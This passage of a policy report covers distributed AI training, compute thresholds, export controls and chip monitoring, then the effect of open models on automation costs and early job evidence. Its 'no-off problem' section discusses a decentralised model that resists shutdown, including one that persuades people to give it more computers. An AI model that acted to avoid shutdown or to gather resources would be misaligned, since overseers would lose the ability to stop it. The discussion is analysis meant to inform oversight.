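The argument doesn't apply to a network such as Covenant's, which anyone with eight suitable chips could join. No list of a dozen companies would cover the participants. On the other hand, a network that wants strangers to join has to advertise, and Covenant's organisers announced their run and published the results, so a government could easily have learned about it. Giving orders to all the participants, who may live in different countries, would have been harder. A secretive developer is harder to find, but a government that finds one has somebody to give orders to.

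*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that a determined, secretive developer can evade compute thresholds when they are used alone, but that chip registries, inspections and whistleblower programmes would restore much of the oversight.

### The no-off problem

A company can switch off a hosted model by cutting the power to its servers. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) considers a model that runs instead on computers belonging to many people, each holding a piece of it. The model would keep working as long as the computers still online held all the pieces between them. Stopping it would require nearly everyone to withdraw within a short time, without newcomers taking their place.

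Money makes this less likely. Long expects such networks to pay contributors with a share in the model, so they lose more by leaving as the model becomes more useful. A capable model might also persuade people to contribute more computers. Long works for Pluralis, which develops this kind of training, but still regards the no-off problem as its most serious long-term risk.

How hard a training run is to stop also depends on how the network checks its members' work. If it checks only samples and fines members for bad work, outsiders could in an emergency pay to join and spoil the training. If every contribution came with a reliable proof of correctness that took little computing, this sabotage would fail, and Long thinks that physically disrupting communications might be the only option. In 2024 no such proofs existed for models of frontier size.

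Long nevertheless argues that decentralised development would be safer overall than the present system:

- Everyone could see the training data and methods, so a developer could not secretly build in harmful behaviour.
- Changes to the model would need the agreement of many participants. Nobody could take the complete weights away and strip out the safeguards, as people can with an open-weight model.
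- Companies and countries would have less reason to race one another if they could own part of the best model together.

The argument about transparency is only partly convincing. Published data would make deliberate tampering easier to find, but developers often don't know what a model can do until they test it, even when they chose all the data themselves.

Shared control depends on keeping a model's weights locked up, which the leading networks haven't done. Anyone can download Covenant-72B and alter it without asking the network's participants. If a network did lock up its weights, the people voting on whether to shut the model down would be earning money from it. The governance crisis on Bittensor also suggests that control of these networks may be less widely shared than their design implies. More concentrated control weakens Long's case, but it also makes the no-off problem less pressing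 for now, because a government could still approach the organisers.

Kryś and colleagues point out that publishing a model's weights creates only part of the same problem, because serving many users still depends on data centres that a government can find. A network that both trained and ran the model could remove this last point of control, and developers were already working on one in 2025.

### Better algorithms erode a fixed threshold

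Thresholds would lose force even if all training stayed in large data centres. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same level of capability with less computation. Estimates cited by Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, put the reduction at anywhere from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Even at the slowest of these rates, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would need far less in three years:

10²⁵ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP

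That is less than the Covenant network has already used. At the fastest rate, getting below Covenant's total would take one year.

This calculation probably exaggerates what a small network could do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many improvements help mainly in very large training runs. Frontier developers have seen efficiency improve by a factor of tens of thousands, while those with small budgets have gained much less. Progress might also slow if governments restricted chips, because researchers need computing power to test new ideas, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes.

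A fixed threshold covers more and more models as computing power gets cheaper and developers buy more of it. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the EU threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Some researchers want to raise the threshold to 10²⁶.

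Raising the computing threshold would spare developers of unremarkable models from the rules, but it would also exempt more of the efficient models that can now do what only giant ones could before. Hyperdimensional gives the example of GPT-4, which models with 8 billion weights matched on important benchmarks within 18 months of its release. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer, which adds nothing to the computing power used in training.

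*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as compromises between the risk that regulators care about and the things they can measure. The EU's version handles this better than a number alone would, because the Commission can classify a model by its abilities and must revise the threshold when technical progress requires it. A threshold seems most useful as an easy way to decide which models to examine first, but it works badly as a test of which models are dangerous.

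### Export controls on chips

Export controls apply to chips, so they don't depend on how a developer arranges a training run. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the agency in charge of these controls, confirms that the requirement also covers any business with its headquarters, or its parent company's headquarters, in China, even if the chips go to a third country.

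How strict the controls are depends on the government of the day. In January 2026 the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications for Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips.

Smuggling is another weakness. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, describes a Singaporean investigation of Megaspeed, a company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. The authorities looked into possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere. Barnett stresses that smuggled chips are hard to find later because they leave no reliable records. China can also make its own chips, as Huawei's support for K3.1 Pro shows.

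Even effective controls limit training more than they limit use. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but that a small cluster can run it. A country cut off from the largest shipments could therefore still use a model that someone else had trained and published.

### The rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy restricted chips could legally rent them in another country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

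The Bureau of Industry and Security filed *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November, and the rule took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers see online. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. US-headquartered companies are exempt from this last requirement if the exporter files reports.

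Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the limit is equivalent to:

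12,000,000 ÷ (989 × 16) ≈ 760 H100 chips

The rule takes distributed training into account by adding up the chips in "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work over a network and operate as a unit. The earlier executive order on AI, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required owners to report large clusters but counted only machines in a single data centre.

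The rule fits decentralised training less well because it depends on where the customer or its parent company has its headquarters, and an open network may have no such customer. Covenant's network was also small, with around 136 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips running at a time, or about 40% of the limit by the same formula.

Enforcement will depend heavily on how well data centres investigate their customers, because the licence requirement applies only when an exporter or operator has "knowledge" of the prohibited use. The rule also does not apply to data centres that use no US technology. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so the details could still change.

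### Registries and checks built into chips

A registry would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is. Barnett considers this fairly easy for new chips, which come from a handful of factories, and much harder for those already sold. Bills in the US Senate would have the Commerce Department track AI chips to detect diversion, according to Tang. A registry would help with both distributed and decentralised training because it covers the hardware before anyone starts a run, but it would not show what the owners were doing with their chips.

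Ansari examined 20 ways of checking this through hardware and rated how close each was to practical use. Some need no new technology. For example, cloud companies already keep billing records of who used which chips and for how long. Software can distinguish AI training from other work using signs such as power consumption and network traffic. It was 95% accurate with cooperative users, but it is less accurate when a run spans several providers. Electricity meters can reveal a large cluster but can't distinguish AI training from climate modelling.

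A meter inside the chip would be more direct. It would count operations and could stop the chip when it reached a licensed limit. One proposal would put 10,000 security circuits on each chip, each with up to 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million of the 80 billion transistors on an H100, or 0.5%, so the chip has room for them. H100s already have operation counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat.

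No working prototype of a secure meter exists. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development, and then another 4 years before enough chips have one. Even if manufacturers started now, meters would not be widespread until some time between 2032 and 2034, and older chips would still lack them.

How much these gaps matter depends on what a government wants to do. If a law requires companies to report their models, officials can still learn about most of the industry even if a few evade it. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to be able to halt frontier training worldwide, and a single hidden run could make such a ban fail. Ansari finds that the tools an international treaty would need most are the least developed, and suggests aiming for hardware that reveals tampering because tamper-proof hardware is unrealistic.

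Barnett also recommends limiting chip sales to small buyers and giving them access through large cloud companies instead. This would keep chips where governments can find them and deprive decentralised networks of the independent owners they rely on. It would also give a few cloud companies more control over who can develop AI, the concentration of power that supporters of decentralised training want to avoid.

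## How open models change the cost of replacing human work

Employers have a reason to replace human work with AI when it saves them money, so the effect of open models on jobs depends largely on costs. When a developer publishes a model's weights, many companies can sell access to it and a business can run its own copy, both of which tend to make AI cheaper. Cheaper AI doesn't necessarily mean less paid work, because lower costs can also increase demand for what people produce.

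### Jobs as collections of tasks

Economists usually study automation one task at a time. In Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's model, making any product requires many tasks, and firms assign each one to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Automation displaces people from the tasks that machines take over. It also raises productivity, which lowers prices, so customers buy more and firms need more people for the remaining tasks. Finally, new technology can create new tasks, such as programming computers.

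The balance between these effects can change over time. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets* (2026) gives the example of American bank tellers. When cash machines spread in the 1970s and 1980s, banks opened more branches and employed more tellers, who spent less time handing out cash and more time explaining services. Later, teller employment fell as banking moved online.

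In other cases, demand hardly grows. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, describes a shop that replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one person to oversee them. Productivity rises, but shoppers have little reason to buy more groceries, so the shop needs fewer staff.

Wages also depend on which tasks technology replaces. According to the Congressional Research Service, pay can fall if technology replaces the tasks that required the most expertise, and rise if it replaces those that required the least.

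### When automation saves money

As a rough rule, a firm saves money by automating a task when:

model cost per attempt ÷ success rate + checking + integration < wage cost

The division accounts for failed attempts, because a model that succeeds half the time needs two tries on average. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) similarly compares the expected cost of a correct answer from a model with the cost of getting one from a human expert. Integration is the cost of connecting the model to the firm's systems and reorganising work around it.

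In an invented example, an employee earning $40 an hour writes a report in two hours, at a wage cost of $80. A model costs $2 per attempt and succeeds half the time, so a good report costs an average of $4 in model fees. Checking each attempt takes 15 minutes, which adds $20 for two attempts at the same wage, and integration adds $6. Automation therefore costs $30 per report, $50 less than the employee's wages.

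If an equally good open model cost 87% less, the fees would fall from $4 to about 50 cents, but the total would fall only to $26.50. Raising the original model's success rate to 80% would save more, reducing the total to $21, because the employee would have fewer failed attempts to check.

Real timings also show how much checking matters. *GDPval* (2025) compared AI models with experienced professionals on tasks from their own occupations. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalysed the results for GPT-5, a model from 2025. On average, experts took 404 minutes to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review a draft, which GPT-5 produced in about 4.5 minutes. Reviewers preferred GPT-5's draft to the expert's work 39% of the time. If a firm keeps requesting drafts until it gets one that good, the average time is:

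(4.5 + 109) ÷ 0.39 ≈ 291 minutes

That is 1.39 times as fast as the expert. Even with a free, instant and perfect model, the 109 minutes of review would limit the improvement to about 3.7 times.

Better models have already brought firms closer to that limit. Tawil reports that judges rated GPT-5.4, from March 2026, at least as good as human professionals 83% of the time. If a tie counted as success and the other timings stayed the same, the work would go almost three times as fast.

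Checking may get cheaper too, especially where software can test the output. But as Tawil notes, a firm may have to check everything even if a model is right 99% of the time. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the cost of human verification, rather than automation, as the main obstacle to economic growth from AI.

The price of the model matters most for tasks that use a lot of computation and are easy to check. Suppose a task costs $5 in wages, while automating it costs $4 per success for the model and $1.50 for everything else. The firm would keep the employee, because automation would cost $5.50. If an open model cut the $4 to about 50 cents, automation would cost about $2.

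### How published weights lower prices

Companies that host an open model compete to sell the same product, whereas the developer of a closed model decides who can sell access to it. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied prices on the marketplace OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5, while 16 companies offered DeepSeek-V3. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, weighted by use, and open models cost $0.23, or 87% less.

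Hosts can't charge much more than it costs them to run an open model, because customers can easily move to another host. That cost can still be high. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026) gives Kimi K3's launch price as $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output. K3 also generated about 130 million tokens on a standard set of tests, compared with a median of 63 million for other models.

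Running those tests cost $2,437 with K3, $3,443 with the closed model GPT-5.6 Sol, and $640 with Grok 4.5, a somewhat weaker closed model. The cost of a finished task matters more to an employer than the price of a token or whether the weights are open.

Open models can also make closed ones cheaper. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a credible alternative strengthens customers' bargaining position even if none of them switch. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that closed developers cut their prices after each major open release.

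Competition from open models probably speeds up the general fall in prices, but the evidence doesn't show by how much. Better chips and algorithms lower everyone's costs, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that, at a given level of ability, prices fell slightly faster for closed models than for open ones. For closed models of moderate ability, the drop was sudden, which may reflect competition rather than better technology.

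Many buyers passed up the savings in 2025. Closed models processed about 80% of the tokens in Nagle and Yue's data, although open models scored about 90% as high on a test of graduate-level science. Nagle and Yue estimate that buyers could have saved $24.8 billion that year by switching whenever an open model was both better and cheaper. That figure is uncertain because they extrapolated it from a marketplace with less than 1% of total sales. Buyers may have had good reasons to stay with closed models, such as the cost of switching, trust in a supplier or wariness of foreign models.

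Buyers have since become more willing to switch, at least on OpenRouter. Taboga estimates that the share of OpenRouter traffic going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% in January 2026 to 23% in July. Use of these models still almost tripled, because total traffic grew nearly eightfold. OpenRouter makes it unusually easy to change models, so the shift in the wider market has probably been smaller.

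### Running and adapting a private copy

Open weights can also affect the other parts of the automation rule. A firm can fine-tune a model on its own records, which may raise the success rate. It can also run the model on its own machines, so patient files or bank records never leave the building. For some organisations, this may determine whether they can use AI at all.

A firm with its own copy of a model doesn't have to worry that a provider will withdraw it or raise its price, so reorganising work around the model is less risky. Moonshot AI paused new subscriptions within days of launching Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand. Once the company published the weights, customers could turn to other hosts.

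Despite these advantages, only heavy users would save money by running their own hardware. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* estimates that running a model with 70 billion weights on eight Nvidia A100 chips costs about $15,000 a month. At Nagle and Yue's average prices, that would buy 8 billion tokens from closed providers or 65 billion from hosts of open models.

The firm would also need specialists to run and monitor the model, and nobody would be contractually responsible for its mistakes. Taboga therefore expects only a small but important minority of customers to run models themselves. Most businesses will probably benefit from open weights through cheaper hosts.

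### A worked example of hours and demand

As an illustration, suppose a service costs $100 per unit, all of it wages. AI halves the hours people work on each unit, including the time they spend checking its output, and costs $5 per unit. The total cost falls by $45 to $55, and competition forces firms to lower their prices by the same $45.

Each unit now takes half as many hours of human work, so sales must double to keep total hours the same. Whether they do depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. At an elasticity of 1, a small price cut of 1% raises sales by about 1%. If the elasticity is the same at every price, the level at which sales double is:

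ln 2 ÷ ln(100 ÷ 55) ≈ 1.16

If the AI costs $1, the total falls to $51 and the break-even elasticity falls to about 1.03. Cheaper AI therefore reduces the loss of hours in work that firms have already automated, because the lower price attracts more customers.

But cheaper AI also makes more tasks worth automating. Suppose the $1 model is cheap enough to take over another tenth of the original hours at the same rate. The AI then costs $1.20 and wages cost $40, for a total of $41.20. The table shows the remaining hours of human work as a percentage of the original total.

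| Price elasticity | AI costs $5 and does half the work | AI costs $1 and does half the work | AI costs $1.20 and does 60% of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sales don't change) | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 70% | 62% |
| 1 | 91% | 98% | 97% |
| 1.5 | 123% | 137% | 151% |

When demand responds weakly to price, the extra automation outweighs the benefit of lower prices. At an elasticity of 0.5, people keep 62% of their hours with the cheap AI and 67% with the expensive one. At an elasticity of 1.5, the cheap AI creates more work even though it does more of the tasks.

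The results also depend on how much of their savings firms pass on to customers. If firms in the $5 case kept half the savings as profit, the price would fall only to $77.50, and the break-even elasticity would rise to about 2.7. So competition between employers matters as well as competition between AI providers.

The example assumes that AI costs 10 cents per dollar of wages replaced in the $5 case and 2 cents in the $1 case, and both figures are plausible. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, compared companies' spending on freelancers with their payments to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies that had relied most on freelancers spent 3 cents more on AI for every dollar they cut from freelance work, and a middle group spent 30 cents more. These figures leave out in-house costs such as engineers' time.

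Some of these companies were already saving a lot with closed models. When AI costs 3 cents per dollar of labour replaced, switching to a free model would save at most another 3 cents. Open weights are more likely to affect jobs by making more tasks worth automating.

Demand elasticities are uncertain for most occupations. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) takes demand into account and sorts 921 US occupations into four groups. The group that could grow with AI holds 12% of jobs, including tutors and financial advisers, whose services many people can't afford. Another 18%, including data-entry clerks and telemarketers, face relatively high automation risk. OpenAI expects 24% to reorganise and 46% to see less immediate change. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the subject, and it stresses that these groups are not predictions of job losses.

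Individuals can also suffer serious losses even when the total number of jobs is stable. The Congressional Research Service points out that new jobs may be in different industries or places, and that the people who lose their jobs do not necessarily get the new ones.

### Whether computing costs cap wages

The worked example assumes that hourly pay stays the same. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, considers what would happen to pay if AI could do all economically valuable work. Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, concludes that the cost of computing would eventually cap wages. If AI can do an hour of someone's work with $12 of computing power, an employer has no reason to pay a person more than $12 for it. In general:

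hourly wage ≤ computing needed for an hour's work × price of computing

The argument has two main premises. First, AI can do every kind of work, including physical work through machines, with some finite amount of computing power. Second, the supply of computing power keeps growing without limit.

Restrepo distinguishes between bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which doesn't. Producing energy is a likely bottleneck, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary. AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, because the fixed number of human workers would otherwise hold back growth. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only if they earn too little to make automating it worthwhile.

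At that point, human work is worth only as much as the computing power needed to replace it. Computing power keeps growing and the human contribution doesn't, so labour's share of national income approaches zero.

Even so, total wages in Restrepo's model are at least as high as before advanced AI, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before. In an efficient economy, they must therefore contribute at least as much outside the zone, and competitive markets pay them for what they contribute. This applies only to workers as a whole, so some could still lose. It can also fail if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for scarce resources such as land.

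The shift in income could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second. Even at the lower figure, 8 billion brains would perform about 5,000 times as many operations a second as all the AI hardware Epoch AI counted in late 2025. But AI may need far less computing power than a brain for many tasks, so the cap could affect some occupations much sooner.

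Restrepo assumes competitive markets, in which nobody can charge extra for owning the model. Open weights bring markets closer to this assumption. A closed provider with few rivals might charge $20 for work that uses $12 of computing power, and a person could then earn up to $20 for the same work. If competition from open models brought the price down to $12, the person could earn at most $12. By this reasoning, open weights reduce the pay of people whom AI can fully replace, but also make the things they buy cheaper.

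The speed of the change depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, Restrepo expects AI to take over tasks gradually and total wages to rise steadily. If computing power is plentiful but developers lack the right methods, each breakthrough can suddenly cut the pay of the workers it affects. Publishing a model could bring such a breakthrough to many employers at once, although Moonshot's capacity shortage suggests computing power still limits how fast they can use it.

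Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, question both premises. They doubt that computing power could replace athletes, because people watch sport for the human effort. Restrepo answers this kind of objection by arguing that a sufficiently capable system could make up for the missing human touch, as when parents choose the best medical care for a sick child. His argument seems more convincing for medicine than for sport.

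Thompson and colleagues also doubt that computing power will keep getting cheaper. The annual improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013, although the specialised chips used for AI have kept improving for longer. They cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already do, which found that employing people would remain worthwhile for decades even if automation costs halved every year.

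Their objection to the claim about total wages matters more for policy. Restrepo compares a fully automated economy with one that has no AI. Today's economy is between the two, so the result doesn't guarantee that further automation will benefit today's workers.

Other models lead to quite different outcomes:

- *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that human labour could remain necessary if machines can't do some essential physical task at any price.
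- Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that wages collapse if AI masters everything people can do. If there are always enough tasks too complex for AI, wages may rise forever. Scarce resources that nobody can produce more of could make a collapse worse.

The idea of a wage cap is most useful for individual tasks. Where AI already does a task reliably, the full cost of using it, including checking its output, limits what an employer will pay a person for that task. Predictions for the whole economy depend on much less certain assumptions about what AI will be able to do and how cheap it will become.

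### Who gains from closed and open supply

Even if AI makes society richer, the gains may go to a few people. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) warns that the market could tip towards one dominant company and that companies might merge with their suppliers or customers. The paper found fierce competition at the time, but the high cost of training gives large companies an advantage. Korinek and Vipra fear that, in the longer run, market concentration could lead to an unprecedented accumulation of power.

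So far, the market for access to models has become less concentrated. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports that a standard index of concentration, on which a monopoly scores 10,000, fell from 4,558 to 2,086. Open weights increase competition because a new company can sell AI services without paying to train a model. But somebody still has to pay for the training, and this competition depends on developers continuing to publish their weights.

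The table shows the likely effects on different groups, based on the arguments above.

| Group | When providers keep the weights | When anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Can charge more than running costs if they have few rivals | Earn less from the model itself, but can sell hosting and other services |
| Owners of chips and data centres | Earn money from the providers' demand | Can serve more customers, but compete with other hosts |
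| Businesses and consumers who use AI | Pay more, usually with support included | Pay less and have more choice of supplier |
| Workers whom AI can replace | Higher AI prices give some protection | Lower prices weaken that protection unless demand grows enough |
| Workers whom AI helps | Pay more for useful tools | Get cheaper tools, but face more competition |

Taboga argues that open models redistribute profits within the industry rather than eliminating them. Customers usually buy a complete service, and published weights don't come with the software, data centres or customer relationships needed to provide one. *Old Moats for New Models* goes further, predicting that control over these assets will keep the market concentrated despite open models.

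Share prices fit this account at least partly. When DeepSeek released its cheap R1 model in January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17% because investors expected less demand for chips. After the more expensive Kimi K3 launched, Nvidia's shares fell only 4.6%, while shares in Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that sell similar models, fell 35% and 17%. Other news also affected prices in both periods, so the model releases can't explain all of these changes.

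Chip demand kept growing after R1, despite fears that it would fall. Nvidia took in $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 and $82 billion in the three months to April 2026, as cheaper AI encouraged people to use more of it. Even when a model's weights are free, a large share of the income can therefore go to the companies that own the hardware. Workers without a stake in those companies benefit mainly through lower prices or better-paid work, unless governments redistribute the gains through taxes.

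### Why free availability matters more than decentralised training

An employer who rents a model cares about its price and quality, not how many people owned the computers that trained it. DeepSeek and Moonshot trained their models centrally, but competing hosts could still offer them. Covenant-72B, the largest model pretrained over the internet, adds little to this competition because it is much less capable than the leading open models.

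Decentralised training wouldn't necessarily lower prices, either, because a network that kept its weights private could charge for access like any closed provider.

Decentralised training would matter more if companies stopped publishing their best models. A network that could train a competitive model and release the weights would then preserve an open alternative, which helps keep prices down. Sharing the network's income with its contributors would do little for the workers whom AI might replace, because few of them own the hardware needed to contribute, such as eight B200 GPUs.

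## What the evidence shows about jobs so far

Economists have more than three years of employment data since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the United States, total employment has kept rising, but young people are finding it harder to get jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI. AI is a plausible cause, though not the only one, and nobody has yet measured how much open models contribute.

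Labour displacement means that people lose paid work, or are not hired, because machines do the tasks. Most of the evidence concerns reduced hiring rather than job losses.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed figures come from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used them to follow a fixed set of US firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in total, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations into five groups by exposure, roughly the share of tasks that a language model could help people finish in half the time.

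Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10% in the other three. Compared with where it would be if it had kept pace, young people's employment in exposed occupations is therefore short by:

1 − (89 ÷ 110) ≈ 19%

The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

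Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Base pay hardly changed, although the data leave out bonuses and shares. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to Anthropic's model Claude. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use Claude to help with their own work.

The 19% figure probably overstates the national effect. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2 in a large government survey. The two sources matched closely for professional, information and financial services, and differed most for education, health and public administration.

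A US Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), looks at college subjects instead of occupations. For new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, employment initially fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because graduates moved to lower-paying sectors. Pay at ADP's clients could hold steady despite this, because people who miss out on an exposed job may earn less somewhere else.

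*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), Anthropic's own study, measured each occupation's exposure to AI by how much of its work people already do with Claude, giving more weight to automated use. Computer programmers were the most exposed, at 75%. Data from a monthly government survey showed no clear difference in unemployment trends since ChatGPT's release between the most exposed quarter of workers and the 30% with no measured exposure.

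The study's method could detect a difference in unemployment of about one percentage point. It would pick up a white-collar recession that doubled unemployment among exposed workers from 3% to 6%, but it could miss an effect smaller than one point. It could also miss people looking for a first job, since many have no previous occupation to classify.

Massenkoff and McCrory therefore also measured how often people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. The rate in exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Some of the young people who did not start these jobs may have stayed in their existing ones, found other work or returned to education. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject, but its hiring result is consistent with the payroll data.

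An earlier, more optimistic study, *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025), found that earnings rose in exposed occupations, with no systematic change in unemployment. The paper's interpretation is that AI had made workers more productive and increased demand for them.

### White-collar jobs that never appeared

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. Its main estimate, as described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), is that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if white-collar employment had continued on its 2005–2019 path. It has 31.9 million of these jobs instead of about 33.4 million.

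White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the shortfall to employers not hiring people in the first place. In the year to June 2026, the share of job adverts for entry-level positions was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed across the broader economy.

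The size of the shortfall depends heavily on the assumed trend. A projection 1% lower would reduce the shortfall by about 330,000 jobs. The researchers also caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that output in the main white-collar sectors kept growing while their employment fell by 1.9% from its November 2022 peak. AI could explain why fewer people produced more, but so could companies cutting staff they no longer needed after the pandemic.

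### What companies buy and whom they advertise for

Stevens used records from Ramp, a company that handles business payments, to track individual firms' spending from 2021 to 2025. The sample included only firms that had bought work through freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in early 2022. More than half of the firms that bought freelance work in the second quarter of 2022 bought none in the same quarter of 2025.

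To look for a link with AI, Stevens compared firms that had relied heavily on freelancers with those that had relied on them least. By late 2025, the first group had cut the freelance share of their spending by 15 percentage points relative to the second. The share they paid to OpenAI and Anthropic had risen by 0.8 points.

Stevens concludes that AI was 20 to 25 times cheaper than the labour it replaced, but the published figures support a much wider range. Heavy users spent an extra 3 cents on AI for every dollar they cut from labour, which implies a ratio of 33. Labour's share of their spending fell by 15 percentage points while AI's share rose by 0.8, which implies a ratio of about 19. The middle group spent an extra 30 cents on AI for every dollar cut, which implies a ratio of only about 3.

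All of these ratios rest on the assumption that AI took over the work the freelancers had done. But the heavy users were already cutting back on freelancers between late 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT. The data also leave out other AI suppliers. A firm can stop using a freelancer much more easily than it can replace an employee, so the ratios are weak evidence about permanent jobs.

In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using software tools. They estimated each company's exposure to agents from how its share price moved in weeks when agent use grew quickly on the marketplace OpenRouter. They compared these estimates with 34.8 million job adverts from 1,784 listed US companies.

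Borri and colleagues' main test used Anthropic's release of the programming agent Claude Code 2.0 on 29 September 2025. Over the next six months, growth in job adverts was 4.7% lower at companies whose exposure was one standard deviation higher. When they also allowed for exposure to AI in general, the difference was about 4.1%, or 82 of the roughly 2,000 adverts an average company would post in that time. Adverts for junior positions fell, while those for senior positions did not change significantly.

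Exposed companies had not been advertising significantly fewer jobs before the release, which makes it more plausible that agents caused the change. But share prices are an indirect measure of exposure, because they reflect whatever investors believe about a company. Job adverts also don't show how many people are employed.

Audoly, Guerin and Topa (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, also used job adverts from Lightcast but found little sign of a distinct decline caused by AI. Their paper, *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor Market Effects of AI?*, compares occupations rather than companies, before and after ChatGPT's release. On the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics, they explain that 40% of workers are in jobs with no measured exposure and fewer than 10% are in highly exposed ones.

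Both results could be right, because a study that begins in 2022 averages over a long period when businesses made little use of agents. Agents accounted for 8.5% of the text that models processed on OpenRouter in September 2025 and 77% a year later.

### Evidence from Britain and China

Job adverts in Britain follow a similar pattern. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) used official counts of online adverts and ranked occupations from least to most exposed. From early 2023 to mid-2025, moving 30 percentile points up the ranking was associated with 10% fewer adverts, compared with the period just before ChatGPT.

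The study also shows that exposure rankings can vary with the language model used to rate occupations. The models disagreed with one another, and for one of the relationships the study examined, a researcher using only one model could have found either a clear positive link or none, depending on the model.

Openings in editing and customer service on the Chinese recruitment platform Zhaopin have fallen since ChatGPT's release, while hiring for AI-related jobs has surged, according to Caixin's *AI Drives a Two-Way Shift in China’s Labor Market, Survey Shows* (2026). The platform's figures don't show whether AI caused the decline. Customer service is of particular interest because companies often outsource it.

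Researchers at ShanghaiTech University tested which features of a job best predicted changes in recruitment. The share of tasks a language model could do correlated most strongly with falling demand (−0.47), according to Yicai Global's *AI restructures China's labor market but job disappearance is false proposition*. But recruitment fell sharply only in jobs that also required little human judgement or presence on site.

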